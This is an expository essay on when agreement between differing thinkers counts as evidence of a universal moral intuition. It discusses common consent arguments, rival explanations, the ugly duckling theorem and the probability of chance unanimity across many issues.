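# When agreement between thinkers is evidence of a universal moral intuition

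## The inference from agreement to a human universal

A moral universal is a moral judgement or disposition that all, or nearly all, human populations share. Anthropologists and psychologists look for moral universals by comparing societies. Philosophers, theologians and essayists have often instead picked thinkers who disagree about almost everything, noticed that they answer one moral question alike, and concluded that the answer is part of human nature. The conclusion may well be right in a given case. But people agree for many reasons that have little to do with human nature, and the argument is only as strong as the grounds for ruling those reasons out.

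An issue is a moral question on which a reader can assign each thinker a position, and a position is one of the possible answers. A worldview is a thinker's whole set of positions and the thinker's reasons for them. A moral intuition is a moral judgement that seems right to someone who has not inferred it from other beliefs.

### The argument in steps

In its usual form the inference has four steps:

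1. These thinkers have very different worldviews.
2. On this issue they all take the same position.
3. A moral intuition common to human beings would explain why they do.
4. So there probably is such an intuition.

Suppose five thinkers have each answered the same fifty yes/no issues. All five say that promises should be kept, but at least one dissents on each of the other forty-nine issues. An issue on which every thinker in the chosen group takes the same position is a unanimous issue. Four of the five may still agree on many of the other issues, so it overstates their disagreement a little to say that they agree on nothing except promises. An enthusiast might say this anyway, and conclude that the duty to keep promises must be part of human nature.

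The inference from step 3 to step 4 needs another premise, because many hypotheses would explain a given fact if they were true, and most of them are false. In *The Common Consent Argument*, Matheson supplies this premise for a closely related argument. In Matheson's example, most of the neighbours have put out their recycling bins, so the truck is probably coming today. The bins could be out because the neighbours know the right day. They could also be out because the neighbours are all mistaken about what day it is, because a prankster sent false notices of a changed date, or because people with too much recycling are engaged in wishful thinking. The conclusion is reasonable because these rival explanations are much worse than the first. For promises, the premise has to be that a shared intuition explains the agreement better than any available rival does, and nobody can establish that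 by examining the agreement more closely.

The argument also assumes that thinkers who share a position share an intuition. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, may favour keeping promises because broken ones do damage, and a theologian may favour it because God commands it. The table records both as a yes, though each has inferred the answer from something else. They may have had the intuition too and built the theory around it afterwards, but the table cannot settle that. The argument also generalises from five people to everybody, even though all five were literate, had the leisure to write, and were chosen by somebody.

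### The common consent argument

Philosophers have long used and attacked this kind of reasoning in theology, where it is called the common consent argument, or *consensus gentium* (agreement of the peoples). In this argument, near-universal belief in God is evidence that God exists. Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, finds an explicit statement of the argument as early as Plato's *Laws*, where the character Clinias says that one proof of the gods is that all mankind, "barbarians as well as Greeks", believe in them.

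Some three centuries later Cicero, in *On the Nature of the Gods*, gave the argument to Velleius, his Epicurean speaker. Velleius says that belief in the gods is constant and universal and does not depend on education, custom or law, and he infers that it is innate. He adds that whatever human beings agree on by nature must be true, so the gods exist, and by the same reasoning they are happy and immortal. Cotta replies by asking how anyone could know the opinions of all nations, and he names some atheists. He also recalls that Athens banished Protagoras and burned his books for a single sentence of doubt. This presumably taught other doubters to keep quiet, and punishing dissent in this way can produce a great deal of visible agreement.

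The argument was also applied to morality. Edwards (1967), in *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*, notes that the theologian Richard Hooker appealed to the agreement of humankind to show that certain moral principles are immediately evident as obligations. The early argument closest to the inference about the five thinkers comes from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. In *Concerning the Certainty of Right in General* (1625), he cited philosophers, historians, poets and orators as witnesses to the law of nature. He did not trust them individually, since such writers bend to the prejudices of their sect and the interest of their cause. But "when many Men of different Times and Places unanimously affirm the same Thing", he thought, the agreement must have a general cause. He allowed only two such causes for his subject. Either the writers had reasoned correctly from the principles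 of nature, or they were reporting a universal consent, which he traced to free and arbitrary will (something like convention). He conceded that the testimonies alone are not enough to tell which of the two is at work, but he left out other causes, such as accident, writers borrowing from one another, or his own choice of witnesses.

John Stuart Mill used the argument to place a burden of explanation on those who reject a common opinion. In *Theism*, published posthumously in 1874, he counts the opinions of mankind among the facts that an inquirer has to account for. Because the human intellect is weak but not "essentially perverted", a widely held opinion carries a certain presumption of truth, "requiring to be rebutted by assigning some other real or possible cause" (quoted by Kelly at the head of his chapter). Mill thought this presumption was weak. He held that for anyone able to judge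 the reasons directly, other people's opinions are second-hand evidence, a prompt to weigh the reasons those people had. Kelly replies that this underrates their opinions, because anyone can weigh reasons badly, and how others have responded to the same reasons is a check on one's own judgment.

Kelly's own version of the argument starts from the claim that a strong supermajority of people, rather than everyone, believe in God. He asks only whether that supermajority is significant evidence that God exists, which other evidence might still outweigh. His central observation is that each person's beliefs make up a perspective on the world, which reflects the person's history, experiences, background assumptions and ways of interpreting things. A belief found in every actual perspective could not be due to anyone's peculiar history or assumptions.

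This is a good reason for step 1, the requirement that the thinkers differ. If a Stoic and a utilitarian both say that promises should be kept, neither Stoicism nor utilitarianism can fully explain the agreement. But Kelly's observation concerns a belief found in *every* perspective, and the table has only five. Setting aside what is peculiar to each of the five authors leaves whatever they have in common, which may include books, schooling, social rank or religion as well as human nature. The inference from the five thinkers also tries to establish that the belief is widespread, which the older common consent argument takes as a premise.

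Kelly's account of when agreement counts as evidence applies here unchanged. Suppose ten people work on a hard calculation and all get 138. If they worked separately, 138 is very probably right, since ten people are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. If one person did the sum and nine copied it, the ten answers are no better evidence than the one. Kelly concludes that the significance of a consensus depends on what best explains it. Like Matheson, he treats the step from "most people think so" to "it is so" as an inference to the best explanation. The step from "these five think so" to "people everywhere think so" is the same kind of inference, but it proposes a different explanation for the agreement.

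### True and universal are different conclusions

People use agreement about promises to support both the claim that promises ought to be kept and the claim that human beings everywhere judge that they ought to be. Velleius inferred that a belief was innate because it was universal, and true because it was innate. Many later writers have argued in much the same way about moral views, often within a paragraph.

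Kelly imagines a world where everyone believes in God, and where scientists discover that people are born with the belief because it helped their ancestors survive, for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In that world, the belief's universality is no longer a reason to accept it. The judgement that breaking promises is wrong might have spread in a similar way, perhaps because groups whose members condemned promise-breakers cooperated better and outlasted the others. That would support the claim that the judgement is universal, but it would leave the case for its truth no stronger, and possibly weaker. Mill had already asked why the innateness of a belief should count in its favour. Edwards reports that the only reason Mill could find was that God made the human mind and would not deceive his creatures, which assumes what was to be proved.

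A moral judgement can also be true without being universal. Most people now think slavery is wrong, but many societies have practised and defended it, so that judgement would be a poor candidate for a universal if past societies count.

The two conclusions also need different assumptions about the thinkers. One common route from agreement to truth is the Condorcet jury theorem. If a question has two possible answers, and each person independently has the same better than even chance of being right, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. In Matheson's figures, when each person is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 62 per cent of the time in a group of 250 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 10,000. If each person is right less than half the time, adding people makes the majority less reliable. Anyone who argues from agreement to moral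 truth this way therefore needs some estimate of how reliable people are about morality, and it is hard to see where a neutral one would come from. The argument for a universal needs no such estimate, because the five thinkers could be bad judges of right and wrong and still be representative of what human beings think. It does need them to be representative, which they might not be even if they were reliable.

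### What a universal could be

"Everyone has this intuition" can mean several things. In *Psychological Universals*, the cultural psychologists Norenzayan and Heine (2005) distinguish these meanings by asking whether a mental process exists in every culture, whether people use it for the same purposes, and whether it comes to mind equally readily everywhere. The answers form a scale from the strongest claim of universality to none at all. The moral examples in the table illustrate what each level would look like, and only the duel is meant as a documented case.

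| Level | Exists in all cultures | Same function | Equally accessible | Moral illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility universal | yes | yes | yes | People everywhere condemn hurting a harmless neighbour for fun, and do so equally fast and firmly |
| Functional universal | yes | yes | no | Anger at free riders protects joint work everywhere, but flares quickly in some places and slowly in others |
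| Existential universal | yes | no | no | Everyone can feel that an act is defiling, but the feeling polices food in one society and rank in another |
| Nonuniversal | no | – | – | The duty to answer an insult with a duel |

The table of the five thinkers bears on only part of this ladder, because it records that each thinker said yes but not how quickly or strongly they made the judgement, or what function it serves in their society. So even if the rest of the inference holds, agreement on promises would support only an existential universal, and a stronger claim would need another kind of evidence. The lower rungs leave room for a single psychological system to look quite different from place to place. The severity of jealousy, for example, varies a good deal between societies, and Singh (2025) reports in *Cultural Universals* that differences in paternal investment and in certainty about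 paternity seem to drive part of the variation.

A universal capacity also does not imply universal content. Every human population has language, but Singh recounts how linguists have gathered evidence that many supposedly universal features, including tense-marking and personal pronouns, are missing from some languages. Morality could be similar. All populations might sort acts into permitted and forbidden, feel guilt and blame offenders without sharing any particular verdict. The inference from the five thinkers is about content, specifically the verdict that promises should be kept. If someone objects that a society has no such rule, replying that everyone has *some* sense of obligation does not defend the inference. That weaker claim is probably true, but we don't need the agreement on promises to support it.

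Some universals allow exceptions. Singh calls a trait an absolute universal if it appears in all human populations, a near-universal if it appears in most but not all, and a statistical universal if it appears above a threshold fixed in advance. Using fire is an absolute universal, but being able to make it is only a near-universal. What people do can also differ from what their minds equip them to do. Lullabies occur in a wide range of societies, but the Northern Aché, a people of Paraguay, have none. Their ancestors probably sang to babies but lost the habit, along with several other elaborate customs, as the population repeatedly shrank. Singh concludes that lullabies are near-universal as behaviour, while the psychological mechanisms for producing and responding to them seem universal. A people without an institution of promising might be a similar case, or might be a counterexample.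 We would need evidence about how they react to a broken agreement to decide which, and an advocate who always picks the first reading makes the claim impossible to refute.

A judgement can also be universal without being innate. Domesticated dogs are found almost everywhere because people passed them on, and Locke objected to defenders of innate ideas that universal agreement can have other sources. Kelly thinks the old debate was wrong to assume that innateness strengthens the argument from agreement to truth. He compares a world where everyone is born believing in God with one where everyone comes to believe by adulthood, in response to experience. Other things being equal, he argues, people in the second world have better evidence for God, since no one there can explain the belief away as innate. This difference doesn't affect whether a judgement is universal, because a judgement that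 every child acquires by the age of ten is as widespread among adults as one that every child is born with. How people acquire a judgement matters only for the further claim that it comes from a shared intuition and not from shared lessons.

### The likelihood ratio and the rival explanations

How much the agreement should move anyone's opinion depends on a comparison. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis, divided by how probable it is under a rival. Here the evidence is that all five thinkers say promises should be kept, and the hypotheses are that a shared intuition exists or that it does not:

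$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{all five agree} \mid \text{shared intuition})}{P(\text{all five agree} \mid \text{no shared intuition})}$$

Multiplying the odds one gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should accept afterwards. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

The same agreement can be stronger or weaker evidence of a shared intuition depending on whether the thinkers had a common source, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of five yeses is 0.8 if there is a shared intuition (not 1, because a thinker can reason past an intuition). Without one, the chance is 0.7 if the thinkers took the view from a common source and 0.1 if they worked separately. If those two situations are equally likely, the average is 0.4, so the ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Someone who began by giving the shared intuition a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to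 4, should move to odds of 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. If a historian then shows that the five had no common source, and the 0.8 stays the same, the ratio rises to 8 and the probability to 67 per cent. If the historian instead finds a common source, the ratio falls to about 1.14 and the probability to 22 per cent, barely above the initial 20 per cent.

Such arguments usually go wrong in the denominator of the fraction, because people who are impressed by an agreement tend to ask only how well their favourite hypothesis predicts it. Kelly makes the related point that a plausible rival can weaken the support for a hypothesis as soon as someone proposes it, before anyone has found independent evidence for the rival. His example is the fit between organisms and their surroundings, which plausibly lent less support to a divine designer once Darwin had offered another explanation, even for readers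 who had no reason yet to prefer Darwin's.

For agreement between thinkers there are five rivals to deal with.

- **Loose description.** The thinkers may agree only on a form of words. Kelly raises this worry about God, citing Mark Johnston's argument that "God" works more like an abbreviated title than an ordinary name. If so, devout members of different religions may not share a belief at all. "Promises should be kept" has the same weakness. One thinker may mean promises to anybody, another may mean promises to fellow citizens, and a third may add "unless breaking them does more good", at which point step 2 of the argument is simply false.

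- **Chance.** Fifty issues give five people fifty opportunities to line up. Some lining up will happen even if nothing connects the thinkers and no intuition pushes them, and it will happen more often on issues where one answer is popular anyway.

- **Selection.** Somebody noticed the promises column after looking at all fifty, or settled on these five thinkers after leaving out a sixth who disagreed. That all five agree on promises, an issue named beforehand, is a different piece of evidence from their agreeing on something or other, and it has a different probability. Selection can also happen long before any modern reader arrives, as it did when Athens burned the books of Protagoras.

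- **Copying.** The thinkers may have read one another, or the same teacher, as in Kelly's case of the nine who copied 138. A long agreement within one tradition can be worth very little. Since Aristotle, Singh writes, Westerners have assumed that people everywhere are best at communicating about sight and hearing, and worse at touch, taste and smell. When a large international team tested the idea in 20 languages, it found no single hierarchy of the senses.

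- **Shared circumstances.** Thinkers who never heard of each other may face the same problem and solve it in the same way. Anyone who lives among people who trade, lend and marry has reason to want promises kept, and can work that out without any special intuition. Singh gives convergent cultural evolution of this sort, along with common constraints from the environment, as a reason why a trait might turn up everywhere. This rival differs from the others in an awkward respect: if it is correct, the judgement about promises may really be universal, and the enthusiast will have been right about that and wrong about the intuition.

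## Deciding what counts as one issue and as agreement on it

Anyone weighing the five rival explanations has to start with loose description, because assessing chance and selection requires counting agreements, and the count depends on how the issues are worded.

### Killing under three descriptions

Everyone agrees that wrongful killing is wrong. The sentence is true by definition, so even a person who thought all killing permissible could accept it while holding that no killing is wrongful. "Murder is wrong" is also close to true by definition, since most people use "murder" to mean killing without justification.

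The rule "It is wrong to kill a member of one's own community without good reason" forbids some killings, such as killing a neighbour to steal his boots. But it leaves open who belongs to the community and which reasons are good, and people have answered both questions very differently. Breakey (2018), in *Same duties, different motives*, argues that moralities share a core of duties, but allows that the core may protect only a person's peers, because prevailing customs so often endorsed the mistreatment of foreigners, slaves, infidels and women.

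A rule that specifies victims and exceptions leaves much less to interpretation. One example is "It is wrong to kill any human being of whatever age, sex, rank or nation, oneself included. The only exceptions are self-defence, lawful war and the sentence of a court, and in those cases killing is permissible." Aristotle would reject this rule because he wanted a law against rearing deformed infants, Seneca because he defended suicide, and Tolstoy because he condemned war and executions. Aquinas could more or less accept it, though he would want to add that a private person defending himself must not intend the attacker's death. All four could have accepted the two vaguer sentences.

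The drop from four to one occurs because accepting the detailed rule means accepting several claims at once (that infants are protected, that suicide is wrong, that executions are permissible), and a thinker who rejects any of them rejects the rule. Adding a claim can lower the number of people who accept the whole rule but can never raise it. Exceptions have this effect only because the rule declares the excepted killings permissible. If it left open whether those killings were permissible, each exception would remove content, and more people could agree. An advocate who meets a dissenter can therefore always restore unanimity by deleting the disputed clause, but doing so moves the rule closer to "wrongful killing is wrong".

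Still, the four thinkers agree on something substantive, since all of them reject a rule that lets people kill their neighbours at will. Breakey quotes the philosopher Bernard Gert's observation that people who disagree about the right answer to a controversial question may agree completely that 99 per cent of the possible answers are wrong, and may also agree on the answers to 99 per cent of moral questions. Gert is right that such agreement is easy to overlook. But nobody can work out a percentage of moral questions without a list of them, and it is hard to see where that list would come from.

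### Why there is no neutral list of issues

Suppose the list has two issues. Issue A is whether eating animals is wrong, and issue B is whether wearing fur is wrong. A vegan says yes to both and a hunter says no to both, so they disagree about everything on the list. But they agree on a third issue, C, which is whether A and B have the same answer. C is a real issue, because people do argue about whether killing an animal for clothing is worse than killing it for food. A vegetarian who wears fur gives A and B different answers, and so says no to C.

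| | A: eating animals is wrong | B: wearing fur is wrong | C: A and B have the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | yes | yes | yes |
| Hunter | no | no | yes |
| Vegetarian in fur | yes | no | no |

Someone might now replace the list A and B with the list A and C. No information is lost, because anyone who knows a thinker's answers to A and C can work out the answer to B. But the pattern of agreement changes. The vegan and the hunter, who disagree on both A and B, agree on C and so agree on half of the new list. The hunter and the vegetarian in fur now disagree on both issues.

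Logic alone does not favour either list. C may look derivative because it mentions A and B, but B can equally be defined from A and C, as the issue that gets a yes when the answers to A and C match and a no when they differ. This is a problem for the argument about the five thinkers and their promises, which relies on the thinkers having very different worldviews. Whether two thinkers differ on nearly everything or on only half of everything depends partly on which issues are listed.

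In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a result that rules out measuring how far two thinkers agree by including every issue that anyone could frame, even though that would seem fairer. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

The smallest useful case has two yes/no features, such as the answers to A and B. These give four kinds of thinker: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. A predicate is anything that is true or false of a thinker because of those answers, so each predicate picks out some group of the four kinds. Each kind can be in or out of the group, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one true of everybody and one true of nobody. If a predicate is true of both the vegan and the hunter, its group must contain yes-yes and no-no. The other two kinds can each be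 in or out, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 predicates. Any other pair of different kinds also shares four predicates.

| True of both the vegan and the hunter | True of both the vegan and the vegetarian in fur |
|---|---|
| Gives A and B the same answer | Says yes to A |
| Says yes to A or no to B | Says yes to A or no to B |
| Says no to A or yes to B | Says yes to A or yes to B |
| Answers A and B in some way or other | Answers A and B in some way or other |

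With $n$ kinds there are $2^n$ predicates, and any two things of different kinds jointly satisfy $2^{n-2}$ of them. Blumson calculates in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that another $2^{n-2}$ are true of only the first thing, and $2^{n-2}$ of only the second. If resemblance is the number of properties two things share divided by the number that at least one of them has, it is always one third for things of different kinds. A raven then resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie. By this measure, two moralists who disagree on one issue out of fifty are no more alike than two who disagree on all fifty.

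The same counting applies to groups. If five thinkers have five different sets of answers, $2^{n-5}$ predicates are true of all five and another $2^{n-5}$ are false of all five. Together these make up one sixteenth of the total, whoever the five are. Someone who is free to frame any question can therefore find questions on which the five are unanimous, and can know this without reading their work.

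### Choosing the respects that matter

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman concluded from the same kind of count that to call two things similar is to say almost nothing until one states in what respect. A blog post, Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), quotes Goodman's description of similarity as "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and pairs it with a passage from Plato's *Protagoras*. In that passage, Protagoras says that anything resembles anything else in some way, even white and black, but that it is not fair to call things alike because of some small point of likeness.

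Protagoras's addition is the natural reply to Watanabe. Nobody thinks that "says yes to A or no to B" is a moral issue on a level with whether eating animals is wrong. But Blumson shows that such predicates are hard to exclude with a rule of logic, such as a ban on compounds, because whether a predicate is compound does not depend on whether it contains "and", "or" or "not". "Foreign" and "local", for example, are each the negation of the other. An influential proposal by the metaphysician David Armstrong admits conjunctions of properties (if something has both) but no negations or disjunctions. Blumson argues that on this proposal each thing has only one property, so two different things have nothing in common.

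Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) groups his duckling with Goodman's "grue" emerald as examples of a relativity that arises from logic and language. "Grue" applies to things examined before a chosen date if they are green, and to anything else if it is blue. Although "grue" looks like an artificial compound of green and blue, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define green from those two words in the same roundabout way, just as issue B can be defined from A and C.

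Blumson's own solution is to give properties different weights. A conjunction weighs at least as much as either of its parts, and a disjunction weighs at most as much as either. Sharing the view that both lying and theft are wrong then counts for at least as much as sharing the view that at least one of them is. Philosophers disagree about whether the weights reflect something objective, which David Lewis called naturalness, or only what matters to the people making the comparison, as Goodman thought. Blumson leaves this open, and researchers can count agreements without settling it, provided that they state the weights and give a reason for them.

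Both practice and theory can provide reasons for counting something as one moral issue. Keeping promises is an issue in practice because people have to decide whether to do it, parents teach children about it, and communities punish those who don't, whereas no community has ever had to enforce "yes to A or no to B". A psychologist who thinks humans have an inborn aversion to hurting someone face to face has a theoretical reason to treat the use of one's hands as an important feature of a case, while a lawyer might leave it out. The psychologist and the lawyer will list different issues and may count different numbers of agreements, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

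Evolving Thoughts recounts how biologists tried to do without such choices. In the 1960s and 1970s, numerical taxonomists hoped that computers would classify organisms by overall similarity, with no theory to bias the result. They got too many classifications, because the groups changed with the variables. They also had to choose how similar two organisms must be to belong together. Bacteriologists tended to pick 70 per cent, while others preferred 90, 95 or even 99. The methods remain useful for finding clusters, once someone has decided what to measure. A table of moral issues depends on similar choices, with the added danger that the person choosing the issues may already know where the thinkers agree.

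### Four duties and many motives

Breakey has made one of the more careful attempts to say what moralities have in common. He calls his thesis moral motive pluralism. It combines agreement about the core content of morality with great variety in what moves people to comply. The core consists of four principles:

- **Non-harm.** One should not murder, assault, rape or steal.
- **Honesty.** One should tell the truth and keep promises and contracts.
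- **Cooperativeness.** One should not cheat, and should avoid at least some kinds of free riding.
- **Constrained beneficence.** One should help people in need, especially in one's own group and where they might return the help, and in emergencies one should help strangers too.

Breakey uses "motive" to mean a lasting disposition that supports all of a person's duties and that the person regards as a proper ground for them. A shopkeeper's passing wish to please a customer does not count. His list includes empathy, honour, the fear of God, ritual, glory and respect for custom, and he points out that philosophers have disagreed more about the motives than about the duties. He notes that Kant, in the *Groundwork*, never accuses his rivals of listing the wrong duties but relentlessly attacks their accounts of moral motivation. Breakey's opening quotation, from Locke, is about promises. It says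 that a Christian will hold that God requires people to keep their contracts, a follower of Hobbes that the public does, and a pagan philosopher that virtue does.

Breakey offers two separate kinds of evidence for the shared core. The first is that philosophers from Socrates to the present have, with few exceptions, endorsed the four principles. The second concerns what ordinary people teach their children and expect of their neighbours, and for this he relies largely on scriptures and lists of commandments. He cites Sissela Bok's finding that the Ten Commandments, the Icelandic Edda, the Bhagavad-Gita and the Egyptian Book of the Dead all prohibit violence and deceit, as do Confucian, Jain and Buddhist writings. He also cites the Golden Rule, whose versions differ in ways that matter. A commandment is better evidence about ordinary morality than a philosopher's treatise is, but a short one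 seldom specifies whom it protects or what exceptions it allows. For example, "Thou shalt not kill" is compatible with all the disagreements between Aristotle, Seneca, Tolstoy and Aquinas.

Breakey acknowledges that his claim covers only the core, so codes may clash over suicide, euthanasia and abortion. He also allows that it may hold only for the treatment of one's own group, and only for a particular region and period, such as Western societies since the Enlightenment. He suspects that these restrictions are too crude. Many older and non-Western codes made no general exception for outsiders, while Nazi Germany, he suggests, was a modern Western society that violated the principles even among its own members. His final claim, which is substantial but well short of a moral universal, is that the great majority of Western cultures over the last several centuries and "a significant proportion"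 of non-Western ones agree on how to treat peers.

The wording of the principles matters as much as the stated limits. A code satisfies a ban on "at least some kinds" of free riding if it forbids one kind and tolerates the rest. A code that demands generosity to cousins and indifference to everyone else, except in emergencies, comes close to satisfying the principle of beneficence. When Breakey words his claims less cautiously, it is easy to find thinkers who disagree. He thinks it plausible that political philosophies also converge, on a core that includes democracy, but Plato opposed democracy.

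### Agreeing about rights without asking why

The best-known description of agreement without shared reasons comes from the French philosopher Jacques Maritain. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, he said, "Yes, we agree about the rights, but on condition no one asks us why." Breakey takes him to be summarizing the view of a group of philosophers whom UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had consulted. According to the Catholic Herald, Maritain's later book *Man and the State* presents the remark as the reply of people with opposed ideologies who had agreed on a draft list of rights. Maritain thought such people could share convictions about what to do without sharing a theory of why.

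Later writers have treated the UNESCO consultation as evidence for much more than that. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, the anthropologist Mark Goodale recalls a political theorist telling him in 2005 that the consultation had proved the principles of human rights to be present in all the world's cultures. Goodale went to the archives, and he thinks this is implausible. He describes how the consultation worked in *Human Rights Back to the Future* (The UNESCO Courier, 2018). UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 surveys in the spring of 1947 and received about sixty replies. Each survey included a list of specific rights and freedoms for respondents to consider. A committee of eight, which did not include Maritain, assessed the replies and reported to the UN Commission on Human Rights. Most of the commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey, and they voted 8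 to 4 against distributing the report to member states.

The vote is evidence against the report's influence on the Declaration, but it does not show whether the respondents agreed. Some plainly did not. The art historian Herbert Read replied that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale, and that the words themselves could not pass between nations without ambiguity and misunderstanding. UNESCO's 1949 book, the source of most later accounts, contained thirty of the responses. Goodale found another 22 in the archives, along with letters from people who had refused to take part and explained why. One of those who refused, the American civil-liberties lawyer Morris Ernst, thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. Inviting people to comment on a ready-made list of rights also makes them appear to agree more than they would if each had drawn up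 a list unprompted.

### One agreement or several

When people accept the same rule for different reasons, it is disputed whether they have reached a consensus at all, as Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. The sociologist Steve Fuller calls a consensus essential if a group decides together on the same thing, using shared standards of evidence and relevance. He calls it accidental if individuals arrive at the same belief separately, each for their own reasons, as respondents to an opinion poll do. He considers only essential consensus genuine. One of his worries about polls is that respondents may understand the question differently, so whoever words it can change how much they seem to agree. Miller requires less of scientists. If they share formalisms, basic categories and standards of evidence, they have enough in common to pursue research together, even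 if their metaphysics differ.

Both ask when a community can be said to hold a view, whereas the search for moral universals aims to learn about human nature. Thinkers who deliberated together until they agreed would be poor evidence for that. The inference from the five thinkers needs what Fuller would call accidental agreement, in which a Stoic and a utilitarian reach the same verdict without having worked it out together. But his worry about polls applies here too, because people who have different reasons for the same answer may well have understood the question differently.

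Comparing thinkers' verdicts on particular cases shows how far they agree on a rule, since a person's reasons help to decide where the rule stops. Someone promises a dying friend to spend the friend's savings on a monument, and nobody else knows of the promise. A theologian who thinks that God enforces promises will say that the money must go on the monument, while a utilitarian may say that it should go to a hospital. The two give the same verdicts about everyday promises between living people who rely on each other, so they have one agreement, limited to the cases where their verdicts match. The sentence "promises should be kept" also covers the cases where they disagree.

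Within the shared part, whether the difference in reasons matters depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that people everywhere condemn breaking ordinary promises, the theologian and the utilitarian are two instances of it, whatever their reasons. But their reasons are relevant evidence for whether a shared intuition produced both verdicts, because each reason is another possible source of the verdict. Breakey gives some grounds for caution here, arguing that a reader who recognises Kant's reverence for the moral law in their own experience should hesitate to assume that other conscientious people feel the same thing.

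### Stating the issue in advance

The remedy for most of these troubles is to fix the wording before reading the thinkers. A pre-specified issue is one that somebody chose before anyone looked at where the thinkers agree. To be of use it needs more than a title. For promises, the written record might look like this:

| What to write down | An entry for promises |
|---|---|
| The issue | Is it wrong to break a promise merely because keeping it has become inconvenient? |
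| Scope | Promises between any two sane adults, including strangers, foreigners and people of lower rank |
| Exceptions | Promises obtained by force or fraud, promises to do serious wrong, and promises that would cost a life to keep |
| Dissent | The thinker allows people to break promises for convenience to anyone within the scope |
| No answer | The thinker praises honesty or loyalty in general but never addresses promises |

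A reader has to settle an issue's exceptions before reading the sources. In *On Duties*, for example, Cicero holds that a person who has promised pirates a ransom does nothing wrong by not paying it. Under the entry above, this is not dissent, because the pirates obtained the promise by force, but it would be if the issue were "promises must always be kept". A reader who settles the wording only after reading this passage can count Cicero as agreeing or dissenting, and will probably choose whichever suits the conclusion.

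The entry for dissent matters just as much. Without it, an enthusiast can explain away any contrary passage by saying that the author meant some other kind of promise, so no text could count against the claim. It also helps to write down a few test cases, such as the dying friend's monument, and decide whether each falls within the scope. Reasons belong in a separate column and should change a yes into a no only if they lead the thinker to a contrary verdict on a case that the issue covers.

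Some thinker will always raise a case that nobody foresaw. The honest response is to keep the result under the original wording, write a new version, and test it on thinkers whose views nobody has yet looked up. Defining an issue precisely also means that many authors will never have addressed it. If three of the five thinkers said nothing about promises to foreigners, the reader can drop foreigners from the scope and start again, but the agreement could then support at most a universal intuition about promises within the group.

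## Calculating how much agreement chance produces

A reader who has fixed the wording of fifty issues can calculate how often five thinkers would agree on some of them by chance. Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if thinkers chose their positions independently, each with a probability equal to its base rate. A position's base rate is the share of some relevant population that holds it, and "independently" means that knowing one thinker's answer would not help predict another's. Real thinkers read and answer one another, so this is a baseline for comparison and will seldom describe an actual group.

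### One issue

Suppose 80 per cent of people say yes to a question and 20 per cent say no. Two people picked at random both say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both say no with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68 per cent of the time. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of course notes on medical statistics, applies this calculation to a 1990 study in which a panel judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panellists agreed on between 60 and 82.5 per cent of cases. If each panellist had called 80 per cent of the operations appropriate, choosing them at random, pairs would have agreed on 68 per cent.

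The same reasoning covers any number of thinkers and positions. Let there be $m$ thinkers and $k$ positions with base rates $p_1$ to $p_k$. All $m$ thinkers take the first position with probability $p_1$ multiplied by itself $m$ times, and likewise for each of the others. They cannot be unanimous for two positions at once, so the probabilities add up:

$$q = p_1^m + p_2^m + \dots + p_k^m$$

If the positions are equally likely, each base rate is $1/k$ and the formula shrinks to

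$$q = k \times \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^m = k^{1-m}$$

For five thinkers and an evenly divided yes/no issue, $q$ is 1/16, because whatever the first thinker says, each of the other four has a one in two chance of matching. For a given number of positions, $q is lowest when the population is evenly divided among them, so any uneven division makes accidental unanimity more common.

The probability $q$ covers both unanimous yeses and unanimous noes. The chance that all five say yes is half as large, 1/32, but someone who would have been equally impressed by five noes has to use 1/16.

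### Fifty issues

With $n$ issues, each unanimous with probability $q$, the expected number of unanimous issues is $nq$. This holds even if the issues are related, because averages add up regardless. The probability of at least one does require the issues to be independent of one another, which they seldom quite are, since moral views come in bundles. Each issue then escapes unanimity with probability $1-q$, all $n$ escape it with probability $(1-q)^n$, and so

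$$P(\text{at least one unanimous issue}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If opinion is evenly split on all fifty issues, the five thinkers can be expected to agree unanimously on 50/16, or about 3.1, of them by chance, and the chance of at least one unanimous issue is 96 per cent. With only eleven issues, that chance is still slightly above half. An article in the mathematics magazine Plus explains coincidences in general the same way, by multiplying the number of possible events by the probability of each. When very many events would count as coincidences, the expected number can be substantial even if each is improbable.

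The enthusiast in the running example found exactly one unanimous issue, promises. If five thinkers chose their side of each issue by coin toss, they would be unanimous on at most one issue about 17 per cent of the time. So the table contains less unanimity than coin tosses would usually produce, although it seemed to call for an explanation.

The result depends heavily on how people divide over the issues. The table below is again for five thinkers and fifty issues, on the assumption that every issue has the same base rates.

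| How the population divides | $q$ | Unanimous issues expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely positions | 0.0016 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| Three equally likely positions | 0.012 | 0.6 | 46% |
| Two positions, 50/50 | 0.0625 | 3.1 | 96% |
| Two positions, 70/30 | 0.17 | 8.5 | over 99.9% |
| Two positions, 90/10 | 0.59 | 29.5 | practically certain |

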